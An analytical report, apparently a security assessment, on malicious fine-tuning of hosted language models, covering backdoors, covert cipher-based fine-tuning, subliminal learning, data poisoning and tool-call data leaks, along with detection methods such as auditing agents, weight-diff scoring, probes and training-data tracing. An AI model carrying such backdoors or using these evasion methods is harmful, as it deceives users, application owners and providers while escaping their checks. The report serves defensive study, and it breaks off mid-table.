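The provider is more likely to find a backdoor if it bases its test questions on the training file, because some of the examples that taught the model the backdoor contain the trigger. But someone has to recognise the trigger and test the model with it.

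### An agent that investigates the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no special training. The agent had access to the training file, the base model and the tuned model. It investigated until it had enough evidence, then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and treat any job scoring at or above it as malicious.

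The agent could use several tools:

- It could read the training file one example at a time.
- It could have a smaller model go through the whole file in chunks and report anything suspicious.
- It could put the same question to the base model and the tuned model and compare their answers.
- It could run a standard benchmark, the same 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used.
- It could adapt that benchmark to a suspected attack, for example by adding a possible trigger to every request.
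- It could write and run short programs, which were most useful for encoding and decoding text.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight of the models were built with attacks based on earlier research. Two of these attacks trained a model to drop its refusals when it received a particular standing instruction, and two were versions of covert malicious fine-tuning. Another hid ten harmful examples among 990 harmless ones. Two trained a model on insecure code, one with a trigger and one without. The last used "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even though the content looks meaningless. Its training data was number sequences written by a misaligned model.

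All eight attacks got past the existing defences. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the training files. In the file with ten harmful examples, it missed all ten and flagged some harmless ones, including a passage about the fear of death.

The other five models were harmless. The researchers had trained them on Alpaca, on a second collection of helpful answers, on facts about proteins and disease, on text in Kashmiri, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in all. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, at three false positive rates.

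| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
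| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Combined auditor with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard benchmark alone, which is the closest of these to a provider's current test, caught 19.4% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Reading the data alone caught 23.1%. The agent did best when it could read the data to form a suspicion and then test the model to check it.

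In the combined auditor, ten agents audit the job separately, then another agent reads their conclusions, looks through their transcripts, and investigates further before giving the final score. This caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single agent can focus too much on a few examples, and its scores vary from one audit to the next.

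### How far to trust the 56.2%

Some differences in the table are implausibly large. At a 1% false positive rate, letting the agent run programs raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a 5% rate it made almost no difference. The likely reason is that each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. At a 1% rate, at most one of those audits can raise an alarm, so one or two unusually high scores can force the threshold up and let most attacks go undetected. It is safer to conclude that a well-equipped agent caught about half of these attacks than to rely on any single figure.

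Having only five harmless models is an even bigger weakness. Even if each of the 100 audits had been of a different job, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Instead, each model was audited 20 times, and Egler and colleagues measured the false positive rate on the same five models they used to set the threshold. Real customers upload far more varied files, so a provider would have to remeasure the rate on its own jobs before relying on it.

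Detection also depends on which model runs the agent. When the agent could only read the data and question the models, it caught 20.3% of the attacks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.6% with OpenAI's o3, both at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, raised fewer false alarms but couldn't get the tuned models to reveal the attacks. The researchers avoided Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. A provider that wants a stronger auditor may have to relax the auditor's restrictions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

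### Which attacks the agent caught

With all its tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. The insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest average risk scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude recognised the danger because its training data included text about sleeper agents. If so, it might rate an unfamiliar kind of backdoor as less risky.

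The agent could often explain the two attacks that used a standing instruction. It worked out the instruction's purpose from the file, then confirmed it by using the instruction in its own harmful requests. It also detected both versions of covert malicious fine-tuning. After reading a few examples, it could work out how their content was concealed and question the model using the same method, which earlier AI models hadn't been able to do. One version was harder because the agent had to keep track of longer passages.

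The agent had trouble finding the ten hidden examples by reading the file one line at a time. Having a smaller model summarise the whole file solved this. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to catch, because the number sequences gave no hint of what the model had learned. When the agent did catch it, it was often by noticing suspicious wording in the prompts and using similar wording to draw out harmful answers.

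An attacker who knows about the agent could try to mislead it. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Even an unsophisticated attacker could try again. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of catching the attack, someone who submitted three malicious jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent, unless the provider suspended the account after the first alarm.

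Some of the alarms about harmless models were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Earlier experiments had shown that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals, and an attacker could misuse code examples written for teaching. The agent also gave the protein data high risk scores because it thought the data was false medical information. A more thorough agent finds more flaws in harmless models, so better tools can also raise more alarms about honest customers. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough agent can get even a harmless model to misbehave.

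### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. An agent that catches 56.2% of malicious jobs would flag about 6 of the 10. With a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious, and it would miss about 4 malicious ones.

The proportion depends heavily on how common attackers are. The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the effect.

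| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 on average | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |

Lowering the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate would make things worse. The agent caught 60.1% of attacks at that rate. With 10 malicious jobs in 10,000, the provider would catch on average 0.4 more of them and get 400 more false alarms.

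Audits are cheap. An audit in which the agent could read the data and question the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. More tools make an audit longer and more expensive. Egler and colleagues give no figure for human review. If a specialist needs two hours for each alarm and costs $100 an hour, reviewing 106 alarms would cost about $21,000, or about $3,800 for each malicious job caught. Adding at least $10,000 for the audits brings the total to about $3 for every job the provider trains.

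A provider could afford this if its customers paid anything like the study's average of $120. The bigger problems are that about 100 honest customers would face delays, and that reviewers, who would clear about 18 harmless jobs for every malicious one, might start to assume the next job is harmless too. The agent's written evidence would help reviewers, especially if it included a harmful answer that the base model refused to give. But harmless tuning can also produce such answers, so reviewers would often still have to judge the customer's intent.

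The combined auditor raised no false alarms in the study, but the test was small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 300 false alarms in 10,000 jobs. It also needs ten audits and a further investigation for each job, so using it on all 10,000 jobs would cost more than $100,000. Using it only on the 106 jobs that a single agent had flagged would cost little more than $1,000. Nobody in the study tried this, and it might not remove many false alarms if both auditors react to the same flaws.

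### What the weights can add

The agent could only read the file and talk to the models. A provider can also examine the weights before and after tuning and the internal activity they produce, which might reveal a behaviour that no question brings out. Researchers have developed several ways to use this information, but the experiments described below all used open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights. A provider could adapt the methods to its closed models, but none of the papers reports that one has, and the guides from OpenAI and Microsoft don't mention any such check.

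The most direct method examines how the weights changed. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers first trained three sets of reference models from the same base. One set learned to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and the third to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of each reference model gave the change that training had caused. The researchers then described the change in an unknown model as a mixture:

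change ≈ *a* × (average harmful change) + *b* × (average harmless change)

Here *a* and *b* are the non-negative numbers that fit best. The model's score is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a high score means its weights moved much as those of the harmful references did. The method needs no questions and no training file. Four to eight reference models of each kind worked almost as well as sixteen.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful examples in the training data. It also distinguished models that had learned to answer harmful requests from those that had learned to refuse them. A content filter might flag both sets of training data, because both contain those requests.

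Bao and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen harmful model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Their method reached 91% to nearly 100% in four kinds of test, and none of the five alternatives exceeded 75%. These figures don't show how many honest jobs the method would flag at a useful threshold. The reference models had also learned to comply with harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the score would rise for a model that had learned to give false answers about flood cover.

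### Turning the changes into words

Other methods are designed to show what a model has learned. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several of them on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Each method compares the original and backdoored models' weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, or the probabilities they assign to the next token. It then produces ranked lists of words that are meant to show what changed. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

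The best method used the weights, and in 11 of 12 test settings it put a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this doesn't mean that the method detected 11 of 12 backdoors. They describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A real auditor would have to pick out the telling word from many lists of unrelated ones. The training file could help with that, but these experiments assumed the auditor didn't have it.

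The study also shows how easily such comparisons produce false alarms. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls. One method, for example, found the trigger because the model had learned to distinguish it from other text, whether or not the model responded harmfully. Every method also failed on at least one backdoor or attempt at evasion.

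The test models may also have been unrealistically easy to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026), the source of one of the output-based methods, cites earlier researchers' argument that this is true of models tuned on one narrow subject. An insurer's model might learn hundreds of legitimate things from the same file, and these would also show up in the comparison.

### Making the model describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report what fine-tuning had taught them. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only on certain tasks. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the model whether it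 does anything unusual.

The researchers tried this on nine models they had tuned with versions of covert malicious fine-tuning. They put a fixed set of questions to each model, and another program reduced the answers to five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of the attempts, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The models' answers revealed that they complied with harmful requests, but never that the requests had to be in a concealed form.

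The adapter's 57.8% isn't comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the adapter had five guesses and no limit on false alarms, and all nine models were malicious. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, because the adapter tends to make an innocent model confess to behaviours from the adapter's own training. A confession alone would therefore be weak evidence against a customer.

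The adapter could still give an auditing agent ideas to test. Across 56 models that had learned to deny their hidden behaviours, an agent with the adapter identified 59% of those behaviours, compared with 53% for an agent with the next best tool. The adapter would suit a large provider because, although it takes a lot of resources to create, it takes few to use on many models tuned from the same base.

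### Probing the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. It may work even when the text looks innocent, because the tuned model has to interpret a concealed request before it can answer. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) trained such a probe on activity from several malicious and harmless tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B.

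The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of the concealed harmful requests in each of seven kinds of covert attack, and more than 99% on average. It had not been trained on three of the seven. OpenAI's moderation tool detected almost none of these requests, and a Claude model that read them detected between 46% and 100%, depending on the attack. The probe also classified nearly all the requests to the harmless models correctly.

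Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it, or on Davies and colleagues' attack. They designed it to check requests while a model is in use. A provider could also run it before release on the prompts in the training file, and the researchers suggest using its score to reject or review whole datasets. But the probe learned to recognise harmful requests, so a policyholder's innocent question about flood cover probably wouldn't trigger it, even if the answer was false.

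### Finding a poisoned task without the weights

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase because the task itself is the trigger. A model might insert a false statement whenever someone asks for a summary. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this kind of backdoor by comparing the base and tuned models' outputs in *Localize-and-Detect*. They found that access to the models' internal activity didn't help them locate the task any better.

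The method starts with a list of 141 possible tasks. It measures how much the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities differ on each task, selects the three tasks with the largest differences, and collects both models' answers on those three. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and never in the base model's, the method reports the tuned model as poisoned.

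The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the correct task for 56 of the models, but many of the attacks had hardly worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, it was right about 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

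The method needs the shortlist of three to avoid false alarms. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because some harmless habit from the training data nearly always turned up in at least one task. The shortlist works only if the candidates include the right task. When that task was missing, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A provider could reduce this risk by taking the candidate tasks from the customer's file.

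The requirement for repeated new wording may matter more in the case of the insurer's dishonest employee. The base model already uses phrases such as "not covered" when it answers questions about flood damage, so if the tuned model used them at the wrong times, the method would probably find nothing.

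## Who would be harmed, and what can be done once a tuned model is in use

Once a malicious tuned model has passed the provider's checks, it can harm the application's users, the company that commissioned the application, or the customer whose account trained the model. An application owner who wants to cheat users rarely needs a backdoor, because they already control the instructions and the software. A backdoor is more useful to a contractor, an employee or an outsider who can influence the model but not everything around it. In 2026, Google described criminals stealing and reselling access to AI services, but its May threat report contains no case of malicious fine-tuning of a hosted model. A provider can stop serving a malicious model immediately, but only after someone notices the harm.

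### Four attackers and their victims

In the simplest case, the attacker owns the application. A dishonest insurer might tune its assistant to talk policyholders out of valid claims. The insurer would deceive both the policyholders, who lose money, and the provider, which believes it is hosting an ordinary claims assistant.

An honest insurer might hire a contractor to build the assistant, or give the job to an employee. That person could train the model to recommend a repair firm that pays them, then hand over a product that passes all the insurer's tests. This deceives the insurer and harms both it and its policyholders. The behaviour stays in the model's weights after the contractor or employee has left.

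An outsider can attack without an account by planting examples where an honest developer collects training data, such as customer chats or public code. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this attack. In the first, the outsider uses the finished application and triggers the backdoor that the planted examples created, perhaps to extract the owner's confidential instructions, so the owner is the main victim. In the second, ordinary users trigger the backdoor without knowing it, and both they and the owner are victims.

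Someone who steals the insurer's credentials could train a model to stop refusing requests and use it to commit crimes against strangers. The insurer would get the bill, and the provider's records would point to the insurer. Harming the policyholders would take more work, because the thief would also have to make the insurer's application use the new model.

| Attacker | Who is deceived | Who is harmed | Does the attacker need fine-tuning? |
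|---|---|---|---|
| Application owner | Users, provider | Users | Rarely |
| Contractor or employee | Client or employer, provider | Client or employer, users | Often, if others review the code |
| Outsider who poisons data | Developer, provider | Developer, often users | Yes, because the data is all they can reach |
| Account thief | Provider, account holder | Account holder, strangers, possibly users | Only if the base model would refuse |

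### Does a dishonest owner need a backdoor?

The main objection to worrying about backdoors in customers' models is that customers have easier ways to cheat. A dishonest insurer could write a few lines of code that detect questions about flood damage and replace the model's answer with a false one. The code would work every time, and the insurer could switch it off before an inspection. A backdoor works less reliably, has to get past the provider's data screening, and leaves a training file on the provider's computers.

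The owner can also misuse what users type without a backdoor. According to *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, Anthropic alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, sent their customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude to train on its answers. If the allegation is true, those customers' messages went to a company they hadn't chosen.

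The objection is correct for an owner whom nobody supervises. If such an owner could do the same harm with ordinary software, an assessor shouldn't count that harm as made possible by fine-tuning.

It is much weaker when someone else can inspect the application. A contractor's client may have engineers read the code and the instructions, where a rule that falsifies answers would stand out, but they can't read the weights. A regulator or an outside auditor has the same difficulty, because the code shows only the tuned model's name. They could ask the owner for the training file, but a dishonest owner could give them a cleaned-up copy, so they would need to get the file from the provider's service themselves.

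A backdoor also makes it easier for the owner to deny intent. Code that rejects valid claims is evidence of intent, but a model that gives wrong answers may just seem unreliable, as models often are. Even if investigators find the bad training examples, the owner can say they came from real conversations. That is easier to maintain once the training file is gone, and Microsoft lets customers delete their training data and tuned models at any time.

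The objection doesn't apply to an outsider who poisons someone else's data, because the outsider has no access to the software or the instructions. It applies only partly to someone who has stolen the key to an AI account, because the thief can't necessarily change the insurer's website.

### What a planted behaviour could do

Misinformation is among the simplest harms to produce. Pelrine and colleagues tuned GPT-4 to be biased against a well-known politician by mixing 60, 30 or 15 hostile question-and-answer pairs into 2,269 harmless examples. All three models gave strongly hostile answers about her, even to neutral questions, though hostile pairs made up less than 0.7% of the data in the smallest version. One of the methods had similar results with a politician from the other party.

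Pelrine and colleagues point out that this much hostile material could accidentally get into training data if a small fraction of an application's users had such conversations. A developer who trains on user chats could therefore harm users without any attacker. The experiment doesn't measure how many readers would believe the answers.

A backdoored coding assistant could harm people well beyond its own users, because developers put its suggestions into software that other people run. To test a method of tracing such attacks, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) reproduced them in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, using CodeGen, an open-weight model from Salesforce. The attacks made the model suggest one of three flaws: building web pages from untrusted input, switching off the check that a website is genuine, or opening a program to connections from any network. For most of the attacks, the researchers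 mixed just 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. Betley and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o show that customers could also teach a closed model to write insecure code in response to a trigger.

The harm depends on what happens to the suggestion. A developer may reject it, or a security scanner may catch it before release. However, Gao and colleagues found that a widely used scanner failed to detect code that attackers had disguised.

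An assistant with tools can also leak data. To look something up, the model writes a structured request, and the application's software carries it out. A backdoored model can put private information in the text of what looks to the application like an ordinary search request. Whoever runs the server that receives the request will then have that information.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built this attack with open-weight models. When a user's question set off the backdoor, the model retrieved what the application had stored about that user, such as their name, location and contact details, and sent it to the attacker's server. The server returned relevant information, worded to steer the conversation towards whatever the attacker still wanted to know. In one scenario, the attack exposed the real identity of an online performer who used a pseudonym.

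Zhang and Pei used 2,500 training examples for each trigger, far more than the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. They chose this number to make the backdoor reliable across many wordings, so fewer examples might also work.

Zhang and Pei consider an attacker who publishes a model for people to download and run. They say closed services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. When the attacker is a fine-tuning customer, the exposure depends largely on who sets up those connections. The provider hosts the model, but the application's own software often carries out the requests it generates, so a contractor who tuned the model and built the application could permit a connection to their own server.

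Wen and colleagues studied backdoors that an outsider could plant through poisoned data alone. A condition that arises in normal use triggered these backdoors, so they needed no special wording. In the simplest version, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a model misclassify text. Other models revealed their confidential instructions in full, or produced a tool request that would send the conversation to the attacker. The researchers describe the conversation leak as a proof of concept, not a dependable way to steal data, and say the attack becomes less direct when a person has to approve each request. They also intervened in a model's internal calculations, so they must have held that model's weights.

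### Cases outside the laboratory

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes no case of malicious fine-tuning through a provider's service. The report draws on Google's investigations of break-ins, its research, and misuse of its Gemini models. The attackers it describes used simpler methods, such as telling Gemini that it was a security expert to get help finding flaws in devices. According to the report, attackers had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities" to bypass the core security of the most advanced models.

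Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups the cases by seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse. Customer fine-tuning is not a separate category, though a fine-tuning case could fall under one of the seven. Anthropic was also unlikely to see many such cases, because customers could tune only one old Claude model, and only until March.

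These reports are weak evidence that malicious fine-tuning hasn't happened. Both companies mainly see what happens on their own services, whereas much of the published research on attacks was done on OpenAI's. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. A successful backdoor might also go unnoticed, or its victims might think the bad answers were ordinary mistakes.

But the reports do suggest why an attacker might not bother with fine-tuning. In February, Google described Xanthorox, a criminal service for customers who wanted an AI model without restrictions. It was advertised as an independent model but actually relied on commercial ones. Its operators had used prompts to get around the safeguards, apparently without needing to retrain the models.

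The theft of AI accounts is much better documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a criminal group that breaks into software projects, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. SecurityBrief reported another intrusion in which the attacker used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes it as using stolen accounts or hijacked cloud resources to get expensive AI services for free.

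None of these reports mentions a fine-tuning job, but a thief who can turn on AI services in someone else's cloud account may well be able to start one. The thief needs the fewest new techniques of the four attackers, because criminals already steal and trade the necessary credentials.

### Monitoring the traffic

The provider handles every request to a tuned model, so it can look for signs of abuse. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI classifies requests by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and an email warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

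OpenAI can also block one user without shutting down a whole application. The customer attaches a code to each request that identifies the user, and OpenAI can block that code. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. It says it may currently restrict or block codes associated with suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and that it cannot unblock a code afterwards.

This system was designed to deal with dishonest users of an honest customer's application, but a dishonest customer could invent a new code for every request. OpenAI also says the system starts with GPT-5, while the models its customers can still tune are versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI may monitor those models in other ways that its guide doesn't describe.

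Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they pass through its service, and a separate system looks for repeated signs of abuse. If that system finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review, first by AI models and sometimes by Microsoft employees. The employees can see only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern.

Customers with sensitive data can apply to have storage and human review turned off. Microsoft may still review their traffic automatically as it arrives, and if it finds severe or recurring abuse, it can ask a customer to accept human review again. A customer who refuses risks losing some or all access. This protects people whose conversations contain medical or financial details, but it also means Microsoft will have no stored conversation to examine if a policyholder complains two months later.

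Privacy promises limit investigations even for ordinary customers. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse logs for no more than 30 days. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 50 policyholders a month a false answer about flood cover, and one in 50 checks the policy and complains. The insurer would then get about one complaint a month. By the time a second or third complaint suggests a pattern, OpenAI may have deleted its record of the first conversation, and investigators would have to rely on any copy the insurer kept.

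The more basic problem is that the provider may see nothing wrong even if it has a record of the conversation, because a false answer about flood cover looks as normal there as it did in the training file. The insurer can regularly check a sample of answers against its policies, which gives it a much better chance than the provider of finding the error.

Monitoring is more effective against an attacker who sends a tuned model openly harmful requests, because the requests themselves are a warning sign. It can also catch some data leaks, but the application's own network traffic is the best place to look for those, because an assistant that uses only the insurer's policy database should not need to contact an unfamiliar server.

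### Withdrawing the model and closing the account

The provider's most effective response is to stop serving the tuned model. Every copy of a closed tuned model is on the provider's computers, so nobody can run it after that. Users of the downloaded models in Zhang and Pei's scenario could keep running them, because they have their own copies. An insurer that discovers the problem first can switch its software to the base model without waiting for the provider. The base model may not follow the house style as well, but it won't have the backdoor.

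The insurer should not delete the tuned model straight away. The model, its training file and the job record are the main evidence of what happened, and the first two can be destroyed by the customer or by a contractor or thief who still has the necessary access. It is safer to stop using the model, then remove everyone's access except the investigators', and then save copies of the training file and the insurer's own logs. The insurer can't save the weights itself, so it has to ask the provider to keep them.

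Replacing the model may be harder than withdrawing it. Further training may not remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, so it is better to fine-tune the base model again on clean data. But a customer who discovers the backdoor after OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January will have to use a model without fine-tuning or move to another provider.

Closing the account stops a dishonest owner from starting more jobs from it. In the other situations, it may mainly punish a victim. The contractor may already be working for somebody else, the outsider who poisoned the data never had an account, and the thief can switch to other stolen credentials. The insurer loses every application that depends on the account.

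Attackers also prepare for account closures. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that automatically register new accounts and combine many Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts into one service, which could hide each person's activity from the providers. But a new OpenAI account doesn't come with fine-tuning, so losing an account is a bigger setback for an attacker who needs fine-tuning, and for a legitimate business whose account is closed by mistake.

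### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

If a model gives a harmful answer, the cause may be in the training file. Reading 80,000 examples to find 20 bad ones is slow, so Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, which starts from one harmful code suggestion and searches for the examples that caused it. It needs only the training data, the prompt and the model's output.

First, a language model writes a structured description of what is unsafe about the suggested code, ignoring details such as the names of variables. A second program then searches for similar code. It converts the harmful snippet *c*, and each part *dᵢ* of a training file *d*, into a list of numbers that represents what the code does. The file's score is

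score(*c*, *d*) = maxᵢ similarity(*c*, *dᵢ*)

The formula uses the file's most similar part, not the average, because a few harmful lines might have little effect on the average of a long, otherwise harmless file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. The language model then compares each one with the description to decide whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight published attacks, each with the three security flaws. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other methods missed 17% to 100%. After the researchers removed the files it found, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Tracing one harmful suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer also remained accurate with 8 million clean files, and against two attacks the researchers designed to evade it.

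In one test, CodeTracer wrongly identified 40 of 80,000 clean files as poisoned, a false positive rate of 0.05%. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the files it identified were clean. A company that wants to clean its data can discard 40 harmless files with little loss, but these errors are a serious problem for someone who wants to accuse whoever supplied the files.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three flaws often appear in ordinary code. A low false positive rate is therefore meaningful only if the clean files included enough harmless code that resembled the poisoned code. The article also notes that CodeTracer used GPT-4.1 both to write the description and to judge the candidates. Gao and colleagues also tested other language models and report similarly strong results.

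CodeTracer depends on users reporting honestly. A malicious user could invent a harmful suggestion to get legitimate data removed or cast suspicion on a contributor. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review each report before the search begins.

The method should work best when the bad answer resembles the bad examples, as it does with insecure code. An insurer's training file would contain many true statements that a policy doesn't cover flood damage, and the search would return these along with the false ones, so someone would have to check each against the right policy. The search would probably find nothing useful for emergent misalignment, because a model trained on insecure code can give violent advice that appears nowhere in its data.

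To learn who planted the poisoned examples, the insurer needs a record of where each example came from and who changed it, because even a perfect search finds only the examples themselves. If the contractor assembled the file without such a record, tracing can show that the file was poisoned but not whether the contractor or one of the insurer's customers did it.

### What a buyer can ask for

A company that buys an application can start by asking why the application needs a tuned model. If written instructions would be enough, the buyer's engineers can read them, which avoids most of the problems in this section.

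If the application needs a tuned model, the buyer should have the contractor train it in the buyer's account. The buyer then has the training file and the job record, and can remove the contractor's access when the work ends. On Microsoft's service, the buyer can also reserve the deployment role for its own staff.

A buyer who can't arrange this can still ask for a contract that requires the seller to identify the base model and the tuned model, give notice before changing either, and provide the training file with the source of each example. The buyer also needs enough access to put its own questions to both models, including questions based on the file. These terms won't reveal a well-hidden backdoor by themselves, but they make an investigation possible, and the buyer learns something useful if the seller refuses them.

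The buyer and seller need a separate agreement on logs, because the buyer can't rely on the provider's. The seller should keep conversations for as long as a harmful answer might take to come to light, subject to privacy law. If the application runs on Microsoft's service, the buyer can ask to see the account's technical settings, which list "ContentLogging" as "false" if Microsoft has switched off storage of flagged conversations. If it hasn't, the entry doesn't appear.

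For an assistant with tools, restrictions in the software are more dependable than tests of the model. The buyer can limit the assistant to a short list of servers and require a person's approval before it sends anything elsewhere. A backdoored model might still try to leak data, but the software would block the request. The buyer's own engineers should set up the list, since a contractor who planned the leak would include the server that receives the data.

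### Who is responsible

Providers hold customers responsible for what happens in their accounts. OpenAI warns that repeated violations can cause an entire organisation to lose access, even if its users sent the offending requests, and tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Microsoft can also restrict a customer's access if it detects severe or recurring abuse. These measures protect the service but don't compensate a policyholder, who has no contract with the provider and will normally complain to the insurer. The insurer may then try to recover its losses from the contractor.

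Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. A company that has an AI system built for it and puts the system into service under its own name counts as that system's provider. The insurer would therefore be the provider of its claims assistant even if a contractor had done all the work.

The insurer's duties under the Act depend mainly on the system's purpose. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or setting prices for life and health insurance. Once those rules take effect, they will require protection against poisoned training data, where appropriate, and logs kept for at least six months. An assistant that answers questions about flood cover would probably not be high-risk, and the insurer's main duty would be to tell people they are talking to an AI system.

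The Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the duty to document a model for the businesses that build on it. A customer who modifies a model can become responsible for documenting the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

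Ordinary fine-tuning jobs fall far below that threshold. For a given model, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Suppose the developer originally trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, and the insurer fine-tunes it with three passes over 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 150 million tokens. The insurer's job would use about 0.0015% of the original computation, which is less than 1/20,000 of the threshold.

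The threshold measures the amount of training, which doesn't reliably indicate how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and fewer than 100 gave it a backdoor. A customer who made either change would not take on a model provider's duties, and would be responsible under the Act mainly for the application and how they used it.

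## How much published research adds to this attacker's power

Published research helps a malicious fine-tuning customer less than readers might expect from its reported success rates. The simplest attacks need only a few examples that almost anyone could write, and the published datasets seldom contain the specific behaviour an attacker wants to plant. Papers help most with disguising malicious data, because few attackers would work out how to do that alone. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse is usually better off using an open-weight model.

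### What an attacker could take from the papers

An attacker who has read the published research knows which attacks have worked and roughly how much data they took, and may be able to download a dataset or some code. An equally determined attacker who hasn't read it can use the same service at the same price, but without those advantages.

The table gives our judgement of how much each type of published work adds to this attacker's power. "Current checks" means the data screening and pre-release tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe, which don't include an auditing agent.

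| Published work | Skill still needed | Cost | Does it work on models customers can tune today? | Would current checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
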